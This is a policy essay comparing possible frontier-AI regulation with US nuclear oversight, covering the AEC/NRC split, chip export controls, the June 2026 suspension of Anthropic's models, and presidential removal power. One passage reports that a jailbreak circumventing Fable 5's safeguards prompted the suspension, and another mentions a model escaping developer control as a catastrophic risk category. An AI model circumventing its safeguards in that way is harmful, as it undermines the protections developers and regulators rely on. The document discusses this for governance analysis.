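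Chips in an undeclared warehouse also emit no radiation and leave none of the tiny traces of material that let IAEA inspectors discover secret nuclear work. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examined 24 of the agency's verification tools for possible use in AI. One is the inventory, in which a nuclear site lists the type, quantity, form and location of all its material. The AI version would be a confidential list of the chips and other hardware in a data centre. Krawec rates its feasibility as low because no international body has the power to demand it. That objection is much weaker within one country, where a legislature could require such lists by ordinary law.

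A developer could still train its model in a country with no such requirement. Controls on chip exports are meant to limit that option, and the United States and its allies do hold the main points of control. The House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) describes the legal and illegal ways China obtains technology despite the controls. In its full report, the committee blames gaps in policy and enforcement, and finds that Chinese developers depend on renting computing power abroad. An advisory body to Congress, quoted in The News' *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead*, believes that China's open models keep it close to the frontier despite the chip shortage. So the controls seem to slow Chinese developers down without stopping them.

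O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", which Hatz summarises, is a larger version of the idea. Member countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and together withhold chips and other inputs from countries that stayed out. This would make it harder to train a model in a lenient country. Critics object that a club of rich states would deepen global inequality, as they say the nuclear system does, and the excluded countries would have good reason to build their own supply.

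### Competition and the pull of a large market

An AI model under review in California can lose customers to a Chinese model within days, whereas a reactor under review in Ohio doesn't lose customers to one in China, because electricity doesn't travel that far. A 90-day wait would use up half of a six-month American lead, and the House chairmen warn that nobody can safely assume a lead that long in cybersecurity any more. A regulator will hear this argument from both politicians and companies before every difficult refusal, and it gives both a respectable reason to want leniency.

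Some theory supports the worry. In a model of technology races by Stafford and co-authors, which Hatz also summarises, the danger is especially high when competitors are closely matched. Even spending on safety can raise the overall risk by encouraging companies to deploy immature systems sooner.

One counterargument is that companies will accept strict rules to sell in a large market. Law professor Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect, because companies often find it cheaper to follow EU rules everywhere than to make a separate product for Europe. There is some sign of this effect in China. A podcast by the research firm Trivium China discusses Beijing's new plan to get its technology companies to obey foreign laws. The plan follows repeated fines and bans abroad, including a €550 million EU fine for AliExpress.

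How much one country's rule affects AI models elsewhere depends on what the rule covers. A developer usually trains one model for the whole world, so a rule that requires evidence about training may change how the developer trains the model for everyone. A rule about a particular feature may have only a local effect, because the developer can easily switch the feature off in one region. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU the versions of its Llama models that could process images, citing the unpredictability of European regulation.

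Foreign competition is a weaker excuse for leniency when a regulator controls sales than when it controls training and internal deployment. Foreign and domestic developers have to pass the same test to sell a model, but a foreign developer can avoid the regulator's rules on training and internal deployment. Requiring evidence about training as a condition of sale would remove much of that advantage, except for developers that publish their weights and sell nothing.

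### The Chatham House argument and a historian's reply

In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a comment for the British think tank Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) reject the nuclear comparison altogether. Nuclear weapons require special materials that are hard to obtain and leave measurable traces. AI is general-purpose software, so it is difficult or impossible to contain, especially once it is open source. They would rather copy the American drug regulator, with a staged launch, audits and risk assessments for each product.

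Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, points out in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were about where the line between peaceful and dangerous uses lay. Röhrlich therefore objects to one common form of this contrast, which holds that nuclear technology has a hard line between the two and AI has none. States negotiated the nuclear line over many years. They took more than a decade after the Second World War to create the first international nuclear authority, and they chose the tools they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones.

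Röhrlich argues persuasively that governments could negotiate which models are too dangerous to publish, and that an imperfect first answer would not be a reason to give up. But an agreement would not help them recover a dangerous model that had already been published. Inspectors can find, measure and take away a stock of enriched uranium that states agree is illegal, but they can't do that with a file that thousands of people have copied. Afina and Lewis are right about that, and a drug regulator couldn't recall open weights either. Their argument is aimed at the IAEA's inspections, though, and applies less to a national regulator dealing with a company that keeps its weights private.

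### Control before the weights leave

National regulators can still oversee AI models whose developers keep the weights, but they have to do it through sales and through the data centres and company staff within their borders. The United States can use all of these because most frontier developers are there, and the EU can use its market. A small country has much less power over AI developers than over nuclear plants. Switzerland can close any of its own reactors, but a large AI developer might respond to Swiss rules by no longer serving Switzerland.

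National regulators cannot stop an open-weight model from spreading once its developer has published it, so a licence should treat publication as a separate, irreversible decision. Only a government with power over the developer can enforce such a licence. For the Chinese models that Airbnb and DoorDash use, that government is China's, and its draft rules would allow most open releases automatically.

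## A safety-only mandate: one hazard in nuclear power, many uses of AI

A government that can control AI developers usually also wants them to succeed, because it hopes for jobs, tax revenue and a lead over rival countries. It may also be one of their larger customers. The US government had similarly mixed aims for nuclear power in the 1950s, and for twenty years one agency both promoted the industry and regulated its safety.

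### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress set up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, mainly to build weapons. In 1954 a new law opened nuclear technology to private companies and made the commission responsible for both encouraging commercial nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) attributes the hurry to develop commercial nuclear power more to fear of falling behind the Soviet Union than to a need for electricity.

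The commission offered companies research in its own laboratories, subsidies for their own research, and free use of government-owned fuel for seven years. Its staff also wrote careful safety rules, but the commissioners worried about having too many. One of them, Willard Libby, warned in 1955 that nuclear power might be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

The conflict between the two jobs became public in 1956. A group of electricity companies led by Detroit Edison wanted to build an advanced type of reactor, a fast breeder, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards privately told the AEC that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. While the staff were still reviewing the application, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking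 on 8 August.

On 2 August the commissioners voted three to one for a conditional construction permit. Harold Vance, who voted in favour, admitted that they would not ordinarily issue a permit on such evidence, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program". The commission also refused to give the governor of Michigan the committee's report.

Part of the reactor's fuel melted in October 1966 after a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant. The plant contained the accident, so the accident doesn't show who was right about the site. But because the commission wanted the reactor, it had allowed construction before it had the evidence.

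### Why Congress split the commission

The congressional committee that oversaw the AEC considered creating a separate safety agency soon after the vote. Its staff advised against one, mainly because a purely regulatory body would struggle to recruit qualified people. Congress instead made the advisory committee's reports public and required hearings on every reactor.

These reforms did not restore trust in the AEC. In 1971 it rushed out temporary rules on emergency cooling, partly to avoid delays in licensing, and critics took this as proof that it put the industry first. That October a new chairman, James Schlesinger, who wanted the AEC to be a referee, told industry groups not to expect it to fight their "political, social, and commercial battles".

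The commission's budget also favored developing reactors over regulating them. According to the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), regulation received $9 million, or 3.8%, of the $239 million budgeted for developing and regulating civilian reactors in 1969. By 1974 its share had risen to 14%, but the committee still called the regulatory division "weak and undernourished".

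Supporters and critics of nuclear power both wanted separate agencies by then, according to NRC's *Our History*. Many critics wanted a stricter regulator, while President Nixon, facing an oil embargo, wanted one that would license plants faster. President Ford signed the law on 11 October 1974, and the two new agencies opened on 19 January 1975, according to Wellock and Boyle's *Atomic Fission* (2025).

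### Separate budgets, heads and measures of success

| Job | Until 1975 | From 1975 | Since 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | AEC | Energy Research and Development Administration | Department of Energy |
| Nuclear research and promotion | AEC | Energy Research and Development Administration | Department of Energy |
| Licensing and safety | AEC | NRC | NRC |

After the split, safety work no longer had to compete with reactor development for money inside one agency. The Senate committee expected the regulator's operating budget to rise from $54.4 million to $125.4 million, with much of the increase going to safety research. The committee insisted that the new regulator have its own research office, so that the regulator would not have to rely on studies managed by the agency that developed reactors.

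The new regulator also got commissioners who worked only on regulation. The AEC's commissioners had spent most of their time on development and left daily safety work to a director of regulation. The committee abolished that post so that the officials in charge of reactor safety, security and research would report directly to the new commissioners.

The measure of success also changed. The development agency succeeded if new energy sources worked, and the NRC succeeded if plants ran without hurting anyone. The NRC could approve no reactors in a given year without necessarily having failed, but the AEC would have had to explain such a year to Congress.

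Separation protects safety decisions from people inside the agency who want to promote the industry, but a president who wants to promote it can still put pressure on the regulator. The president nominates the heads of both agencies, and White House direction of the NRC since 2025 has brought back some of the old pressure.

### Radiation dose as a common measure

The NRC can keep to a narrow mandate largely because one hazard, radiation, accounts for most of its work. Doses from very different sources of radiation can be compared on one scale, measured in rem. NRC rules limit a member of the public to 0.1 rem a year from a licensee's operations and a worker to 5 rem a year.

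Regulators usually assume that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to dose, with no safe level. A common estimate is 5 deaths for every 10,000 rem of total dose across everyone exposed. If a leak gives 10,000 people 0.01 rem each, the total is 100 rem, and the expected number of deaths is 0.05. The same calculation works for a hospital's cobalt source or a waste store, so one agency can compare these risks and decide which needs more attention.

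Scientists still argue about the effects of very low doses. The 2025 executive order on reforming the NRC told it to reconsider the assumption that risk rises in proportion to dose, even at very low doses, along with the principle of keeping doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). Guerra and Khlaaf, in a report for the AI Now Institute, object that nobody has a well-tested alternative. Energy Innovation Reform Project's *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (2026) recommends only that the NRC assess the value of ALARA. Both sides of this dispute are still arguing about the same quantity, radiation dose.

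A narrow mandate can leave harms unregulated. In the 1960s nuclear plants discharged warm water that could kill fish, and the AEC refused to regulate it because its legal authority covered only radiation. The courts agreed that the AEC lacked this authority, but the commission also feared that requiring cooling equipment would put nuclear plants at a commercial disadvantage against coal. Congress later gave it the authority and applied similar rules to most fossil fuel plants.

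The mandate's limits were a political choice as well as a result of physics. Nuclear technology is dual-use, meaning it has civilian and military purposes, and a power reactor makes plutonium as a by-product. Governments negotiated the international line between the two uses, and Röhrlich shows that they had mixed aims. President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" proposal, for example, was meant to limit the spread of weapons but also to make nuclear development look legitimate. In 1974 Congress drew its own line when it left weapons with the development agency and told the NRC to guard civilian plutonium against theft.

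### One model for medicine, hacking and office work

A legislature could try to draw such a line for AI, but the same model may help a doctor read a scan, a thief break into a bank, a biologist design a protein and a clerk write letters. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz, two specialists in military technology, make this a main argument against comparing AI to nuclear technology.

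Kahn and Horowitz describe AI as a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a weapon. Nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, and weapons are nuclear technology's most important use in world politics. Most uses of AI, by contrast, will probably be commercial, and agencies already oversee many of them, from bank loans to consumer products. Kahn and Horowitz would improve those agencies and draw on bodies such as the American drug regulator and the International Civil Aviation Organization. They worry that nuclear-style plans for AI waste time and overemphasize weapons.

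The argument is about the international system for stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, so it doesn't apply fully to a domestic regulator, but it does identify a problem for one. A regulator told to make AI "safe" would have to compare a missed tumour, a hacked hospital, an unfair job rejection and help with a biological weapon, without a common unit like the rem, which nuclear regulators use for radiation dose. It would need to know about medicine, employment and warfare, and officials in every other department would have a reason to intervene.

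Rejecting an AI model also sacrifices more benefits than rejecting a reactor. When the NRC rejects a reactor, other power stations can usually supply the electricity. An AI regulator that rejects a model blocks all its uses, including the harmless ones, although an older model may be good enough for many of them.

Although AI has many uses, a regulator's mandate could be limited to catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 defines this as a material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from one of a few causes, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. Thomas proposes a body that would write rules only against catastrophic risk. The law would list the subjects those rules could cover, and the body's federal supervisor could not edit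 them to cover anything else.

Deaths and dollar losses are a much cruder measure than radiation dose, because nobody can calculate them in advance for a new model. But a regulator can still use them to decide which cases to leave to the agencies that already oversee hospitals, employers and schools.

Hacking shows how hard the list is to write. SB 53's clause on cyberattacks covers a model that acts without meaningful human oversight, so a person who uses a model to attack a power grid seems to fall outside it. A broader clause would cover that person but could also cover security staff who use the same model to find and repair flaws. The list would also omit some serious harms, such as a chatbot encouraging one teenager's suicide. As with the warm water from nuclear plants, someone else would need clear authority over the harms left out of the regulator's list.

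In 2025 Kahn and Horowitz thought it was uncertain whether AI would help unskilled people make weapons of mass destruction. Since then, the risk of hacking has become concrete enough for the American government to act on it, without a list of harms or a separate regulator.

### The June 2026 orders

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Just Security points out that the president could not lawfully have imposed licensing without authority from Congress.

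Ten days later, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban also applied inside the United States, and Fortune (2026) reported that it included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards. By the company's account, the method amounted to asking Fable to read a particular program and fix its flaws, which other public models could also do. Anthropic argued that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. It also said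 the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

The government's concern may still have been reasonable. It feared that hostile actors could bypass the safeguards, and a list of software flaws is as useful for attacking a system as for repairing it. *Fable's Return and Fallout* traces the warning to researchers at Amazon and reports that Anthropic added new safeguards before the government lifted the controls. That suggests the safeguards could be improved, but not that a complete shutdown was necessary.

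On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. OpenAI confirmed the same day that its new GPT-5.6 models would at first go only to organisations vetted by the government. PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems* reports that OpenAI had not planned these limits and adopted them at the White House's request. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as saying that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

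The controls on Anthropic ended on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that access returned on 1 July. Thomas notes that the government lifted both companies' restrictions through informal negotiations.

An October article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes the result as licensing in practice. Critics with quite different politics agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it involuntary preapproval, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as voluntary "in name only".

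It had no application, no published test and no burden of proof known in advance, so it lacked most of what makes a licence useful to a regulator. Its legal basis was also doubtful. An essay in the Harvard Law Review calls export-control law a "strained fit", partly because the administration had withdrawn a rule that would have created a control category for model weights.

### Promoter, customer and judge

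The Commerce Department, which issued the June order, also promotes American industry. The government was also Anthropic's customer. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, adds that Anthropic still relied heavily on federal contracts and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

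Outsiders could not tell whether Commerce was responding to a dangerous model or to a difficult company, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raises both possibilities. The commerce secretary said that the government had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests, which did not settle the question. A safety regulator would have had to say which hazard had been reduced and by how much.

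The mixture of roles can also make the government too lenient. A defence department that wants a powerful new model, or a commerce department that wants to beat China, has a reason to approve a model early. Anthropic's promises after the dispute, including government tests before release and teams devoted to federal priorities, may well improve safety, but they also make the company more useful to the government that judges it.

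Moving release decisions to a separate agency would remove most of this conflict. The Defense Department could still buy models, Commerce could still promote them, and both could give the regulator evidence, but neither could approve or block a release.

### Findings that have to stay secret

A separate regulator would still have to keep some of its evidence secret. Suppose a developer testing an unreleased model found that the model could break some of the encryption that protects the internet. The regulator would have good reason to block the release until banks and governments had changed their systems.

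Publishing the method before then would help attackers, so the regulator could not publish its best reason for refusing. The same applies to a test that shows how a model helps with a biological weapon.

This secrecy weakens the regulator's case for its independence. Open proceedings let outsiders compare a decision with the evidence. Without that evidence, they can't tell whether a refusal was meant to protect the public or to favour a competitor. A government may also want to keep a weakness secret, because its spies can exploit it until other people fix their systems.

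Officials can also use secrecy to hide ordinary conflicts. The AEC withheld the 1956 report from Michigan, although the report's conclusion that the commission lacked evidence about the site would not have helped anyone build a bomb. The secrecy in June 2026 also covered more than technical details. The government did not publish the order itself, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier* complained that the administration was also classifying how its voluntary reviews would work, even though most laboratory staff have no security clearance.

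A regulator could keep a method secret and still publish the decision, the legal ground, the type of hazard and the vote. The NRC does something similar with plant security when it discloses that an inspection found a problem, but not how to exploit it. Reviewers who have security clearances and don't answer to the regulator should see everything, and a judge should be able to examine the evidence in private. Each secret should have a review date.

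The regulator could also show the evidence to experts from an allied government. They would help check whether a danger is real, but they would be less likely to reveal that their ally had treated one company unfairly.

### Whether a safety-only regulator refuses too much

Critics of a safety-only regulator argue that it will be too cautious, because the public blames it for accidents but not for lost benefits. Suppose a reactor would bring benefits worth $500 million a year, and a proposed rule would delay it by a year but cut expected accident losses by $1 million a year. Over 60 years the rule would save $60 million and cost $500 million, but a regulator judged only on accidents would still adopt it.

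In *Conflict of Interest*, Devanney defends the AEC's double role on these grounds. He argues that its plants of the late 1960s produced some of the cheapest electricity ever and harmed no member of the public. People can die when a nuclear plant never opens, because coal kills hundreds of times as many people as nuclear power per unit of electricity, mostly through air pollution.

In 1974 the AEC expected 1,000 American reactors by 2000, but there were only 104. The NRC imposed many new requirements after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and companies had to change half-built plants. High interest rates in the early 1980s made each year of delay very expensive. After 1978 the NRC authorised no new reactor construction until 2012.

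But American companies ordered no new reactors after 1978, so orders had stopped before the accident and the rules that followed it. Growth in demand for electricity had slowed, and many companies could no longer afford the plants they had planned. The NRC also continued to license reactors, issuing more than 40 full-power licences in the nine years after August 1980, by Walker and Wellock's count.

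*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) traced more than half of the rise in American nuclear construction costs from 1976 to 1987 to "soft" factors such as supervising workers. Safety rules probably caused some of that supervision, so the finding does not rule out NRC regulation as a cause, but it makes regulation unlikely to be the only one.

The more recent evidence favours the NRC. Between 2012 and 2018 it issued combined licences for 14 new reactors, and companies have finished only two of them, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The average American price of natural gas had fallen from nearly $9 per million British thermal units in 2008 to less than $3 in 2012. The NRC reviewed Vogtle's application in about four years. Construction then finished about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate.

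France is a better example for the critics. It built most of its reactors while its safety authority was part of the industry ministry. But it also had a single state-owned electricity company, standard designs and government-backed finance, so the weaker separation may have contributed little to the construction programme. Overall, the NRC probably made nuclear plants slower and more expensive to build, but cheap gas, finance and poor construction seem to explain most of the recent failure to build them.

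Congress responded to the criticism with the ADVANCE Act of July 2024, which required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would be efficient and would not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits to society. In January 2025 the NRC adopted a statement that describes its work as "enabling" the safe use and deployment of nuclear technology.

This does not recreate the AEC, because the NRC still does not design reactors or give out subsidies. A duty to avoid unnecessary limits is reasonable, since it requires the regulator to consider drawbacks it might otherwise ignore. The goal of "enabling" deployment is riskier, because a company or a president can treat a low number of approvals as evidence of failure, even if the applications were poor.

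An AI regulator would face the same temptation to refuse, which could mean losing medical research and better defence against hackers. But those benefits already have powerful advocates in the companies, the Commerce Department and the White House. The regulator should have to publish the likely harm from each delay and consider less restrictive measures, such as limiting one ability of a model instead of blocking all of it. The Senate committee's 1974 bill similarly required the new nuclear regulator to report every year on the benefits, costs and risks of nuclear power.

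### A separate agency with a short list of harms

The safety-only mandate carries over to AI if Congress changes what it covers. The nuclear mandate depends on there being one main hazard, and AI has no single one, so the law would have to name a few catastrophic harms and leave the rest to existing agencies. Congress could keep regulation separate from industry promotion without such a change, because an AI safety agency could work outside the Commerce Department, with its own budget and head, however many uses the models have.

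The list would need revision as models gain new abilities. Congress should make those changes by law, after advice from the regulator, because an administration that could add "American interests" to the list could again block a model for almost any reason.

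## Fixed terms and protection from dismissal

A law can list the hazards a regulator must consider, but its leaders may still decide as the president wishes if the president can dismiss them. Congress tried to prevent this at the NRC with rules on how commissioners take and leave office.

### The rules for NRC commissioners

The president nominates the NRC's five commissioners, the Senate confirms them, and the president chooses one as chair. The statute, available on govinfo, gives each a five-year term and allows no more than three members from the same party. The first five commissioners served terms of one to five years, so one term now ends every 30 June, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The NRC*. The president may dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

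On a five-member commission, anyone who wants a particular decision has to persuade three people instead of one. Because the terms are staggered, a president who takes office in January can fill one seat that summer and, unless somebody leaves early, will not have appointed three commissioners until the third summer. The party limit leaves at least two seats for people outside the president's party, who can publish a dissent if the majority gives way to pressure. These safeguards depend on the protection from dismissal, because a president who can dismiss commissioners at will does not have to wait for their terms to end.

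These rules have never kept politics out of the NRC. Adam Stein points out in *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* that presidents have picked commissioners to stop a nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, or to expand regulation after Fukushima. A commissioner who hopes for a second term also has a reason to please the president.

Protection from dismissal can also keep poor performers in office. By Stein's count, commissioners have taken an average of 270 days to vote on staff proposals since 2019, although their own standard is 18 to 60 days. No president dismissed any of them for neglect of duty. In 2011 four commissioners complained to the White House that the chair, Gregory Jaczko, was intimidating staff. President Obama's aides quietly pressed Jaczko to resign, but the problem continued for another seven months.

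### Changes at the NRC since 2025

In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies to send their significant draft rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office. Camacho explains in *How the NRC lost its independence* (2026) that the public now sees an NRC draft only after the agency and OIRA agree on it. If they cannot agree, the president decides.

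The May 2025 order on reforming the NRC required the agency to overhaul its rules within 18 months, a deadline that Nuclear News gives as 23 November 2026. The order also assigned the agency a representative from the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk once led.

On 13 June 2025, the White House emailed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, a Democrat, to say that his position was terminated. His term ran until 2029. Hanson said that the president had given no cause, and called the dismissal illegal.

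Democrats held three of the five seats when Trump took office, and no Democrat's term was due to end before June 2027. Hanson's dismissal helped give Republicans a majority by December 2025, about 18 months earlier than the staggered terms would have allowed. With three Republicans and two Democrats, the commission still complied with the limit on members from one party.

One Republican, Annie Caputo, also left. She resigned that summer, citing family reasons. But three people with knowledge of an earlier White House meeting told Camacho that the president's personnel director had made clear there that the energy secretary was in charge. Two of them said Caputo was furious afterwards.

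The NRC lost more than a tenth of its staff in Trump's first year back in office. About a third of those who left took a government buyout, and the rest resigned or lost their jobs. The agency fired its executive director for operations, and its new general counsel came from the Energy Department.

That department, which promotes nuclear power, now has officials on a committee that steers the NRC's reforms. In January 2026 it dropped its own ALARA rule on radiation doses, partly to advance talks with the NRC about relaxing the NRC's standards. Under the 2025 orders, the NRC would also give a lighter review to reactor designs that the Energy or Defense Department has already authorised.

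David Wright, then the NRC's chair, told senators that an Energy Department official had expected the agency to "sort of rubber-stamp" such designs, and that he had objected. Another person familiar with the meeting said that Wright had mischaracterised a proposal for the two agencies to review designs at the same time. NRC guidance from January 2026 lets its staff observe the other departments' reviews and ask questions early, but reaffirms the NRC's responsibility for commercial reactors. Stephen Burns, a former NRC chair, welcomed the guidance but wants to see what the NRC does with designs the other departments have approved.

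Three current officials told Camacho that the NRC makes major decisions only with the consent of the Energy Department or the White House. Two Energy Department officials said that the government-efficiency representative had not told commissioners how to vote on specific items. Both accounts can be true, because commissioners who have seen a colleague dismissed may vote as the administration wants without being told to.

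### How long White House review takes

The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) Tracker* (2026) recorded an average review of 70 days for NRC rules, as of 1 September. The times for single rules varied widely:

| Rule | Stage | Days with OIRA |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives to credit ratings | Final | 358, and still there |
| Fusion machines | Proposed | 211 |
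| Radiation protection | Proposed | 41 |
| Part 53, for advanced reactors | Final | 26 |
| Designs already authorised by the Energy or Defense Department | Proposed | 11 |

The 70-day average includes four reviews that OIRA had not finished. The 20 finished reviews averaged 63 days. These have become faster, falling from an average of 156 days for the three that began in 2025 to 47 days for the 17 that began in 2026. One reason may be an October 2025 memo, described by the law firm Morgan Lewis, that set shorter timelines for reviewing deregulatory rules. If so, a rule that loosens safety requirements can now pass White House review faster than one that tightens them.

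A two-month delay is short compared with the commissioners' own 270 days, and it matters less for independence than the secrecy does. One person who knew of the communications between the two offices told Camacho that OIRA wanted "no daylight" between the White House and the NRC. Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the nuclear industry, objects that the public can no longer judge how much political influence there is.

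OIRA reviews general rules and guidance, but the commissioners decide individual reactor licences. A president therefore cannot influence a licensing decision through OIRA review, but can do so through the power to dismiss commissioners.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

In March 2025, Trump dismissed the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The FTC's statute allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the same grounds as in the NRC's statute. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued to get her job back. The Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026.

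Slaughter relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case about an earlier FTC commissioner. The Court ruled that Congress could protect FTC members from dismissal because their work was mainly "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative" and involved no executive power. Congress later created dozens of agencies with similar protection. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that later cases had left almost nothing of that decision, and added, "If anything more is left of *Humphrey's*, we overrule it."

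His reasoning runs as follows:

1. The Constitution gives the executive power to one president.
2. No president can carry out every law alone, so other officials use that power on the president's behalf.
3. Voters hold the president responsible for what those officials do, so the president must be able to dismiss them at will.
4. The FTC makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues in court, all of which are executive work.
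5. Congress therefore cannot protect its members from dismissal.

Roberts also argued that an agency independent of the president is still subject to politics, because Congress gains influence over it instead. The NRC's history partly supports him. Stein notes that Congress once forced the NRC to withdraw a policy on radiation risks too small to regulate.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She began with nuclear energy as an example of work that Congress and presidents had agreed to keep at a distance from party politics, and later named the NRC among the agencies that would probably become "purely executive". She argued that the Constitution does not mention a presidential power to remove officials, and that presidents had been signing laws with this kind of protection from dismissal since 1887. She also warned that fixed terms and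 party limits are much weaker without that protection. The FTC, for example, now has only two members, both Republicans.

The Supreme Court did not rule on the NRC. *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) quotes two law specialists on the federal energy regulator, which is in a similar position. Ari Peskoe of Harvard notes that the ruling doesn't explicitly end that agency's protection, while Joel Eisen of the University of Richmond says that no legal doctrine now stops a president from removing its members. Both points apply to the NRC. Its statute still contains the protection, but the NRC makes binding rules, grants licences and fines companies, so a commissioner who sued over a dismissal would very probably lose.

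### What the ruling leaves open

The justices left room for an exception for the Federal Reserve, the central bank, because it may follow in the tradition of two early national banks that presidents did not fully control. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, they ruled against Trump's dismissal of a Federal Reserve governor. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* describes that ruling as narrow and says it found that the administration had not let the governor argue her case. Sotomayor asked why only monetary policy deserves an exception. The exception is unlikely to help a nuclear or AI regulator, since neither has an eighteenth-century forerunner.

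It is also unclear whether Congress can still protect lower-ranking officials and ordinary civil servants. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority but wrote separately, noted that the government had moved tens of thousands of positions into a category with weaker protection. This matters for all technical regulators because their staff write the safety findings that their heads act on.

Bodies that only investigate and inform may be exempt from the rule. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work, and the majority contrasted the power to sue with powers of "an investigative and informative nature". But Sotomayor expects even the Chemical Safety Board, which only investigates accidents and makes recommendations, to lose its independence.

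### A US commission for AI

An AI commission that could license models, make rules and fine companies would use executive power, as the FTC does, so Congress probably could not protect its members from dismissal. Sunstein thinks a public promise by the president to dismiss them only for cause could still matter, even though nobody could enforce it.

Such a promise would have some value, because breaking it would attract attention and might make replacements harder to get through the Senate. But it would not bind the next president, and commissioners would know that it could end whenever they made an unpopular decision. Hanson lost his job while a statute and a 90-year-old precedent still favoured him, so a promise alone would be a weak defence.

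Congress could instead split the work. An independent body that reported to Congress would test models and publish its findings, and a commission under the president would decide what to do about them. The president could overrule a finding but not suppress it. It is uncertain whether the courts would accept this arrangement, especially if the testing body could force companies to hand over unreleased models.

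Another option is to make dismissals inconvenient. The NRC needs three votes to act. If an AI commission had the same rule and models needed its approval, dismissing three members would stop all approvals until the Senate confirmed replacements. This would discourage a president who wanted quick approvals, but not one who wanted to delay a particular company's model.

Gorsuch asked whether Congress would have given independent agencies so much power had it known that presidents would come to control them. Congress would create an AI commission knowing this. If the commission could issue emergency orders, as Sunstein wants, a president could press for one against a company that had annoyed the White House. The law should therefore define the emergencies narrowly and let a court review each order quickly.

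### CAISSI's reporting line

The ruling changed nothing for CAISSI, because its heads never had protection from dismissal. The Commerce Department could replace the director at any time and let other officials share control of the centre. Reuters relays a report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to co-manage it around April 2026. They were Michael Kratsios, who heads the science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The three CAISSI officials due to move to the White House in the autumn would report to them.

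When the staff's informal reporting to a White House office became public in November, the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. It said in a statement that Trump had established a "Super Intelligence Force", had commissioned his science advisers to report on risks, and would ensure continued American leadership in the technology. It did not deny the new reporting line or explain who could change the centre's findings.

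Even now, political pressure is easier to see at the NRC than at CAISSI. The NRC's commissioners testify before the Senate, and an outside group can track how long its rules spend at the White House. The public learned of CAISSI's informal reporting line only because two former officials spoke anonymously, and by then the centre had stopped publishing its research.

### The case for presidential control

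Supporters of presidential control say that voters can punish a president for a bad decision but can do nothing about a commissioner they have never heard of. They also expect faster licensing. NRC (2026) credits the May 2025 order with a year of unusual progress, and the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, called the order "the catalyst". The agency issued TerraPower the first construction permit for a commercial advanced reactor in decades. It renewed the licences of 18 reactors, finishing one review in under 12 months, the fastest ever. It also completed Part 53 almost two years before Congress's deadline.

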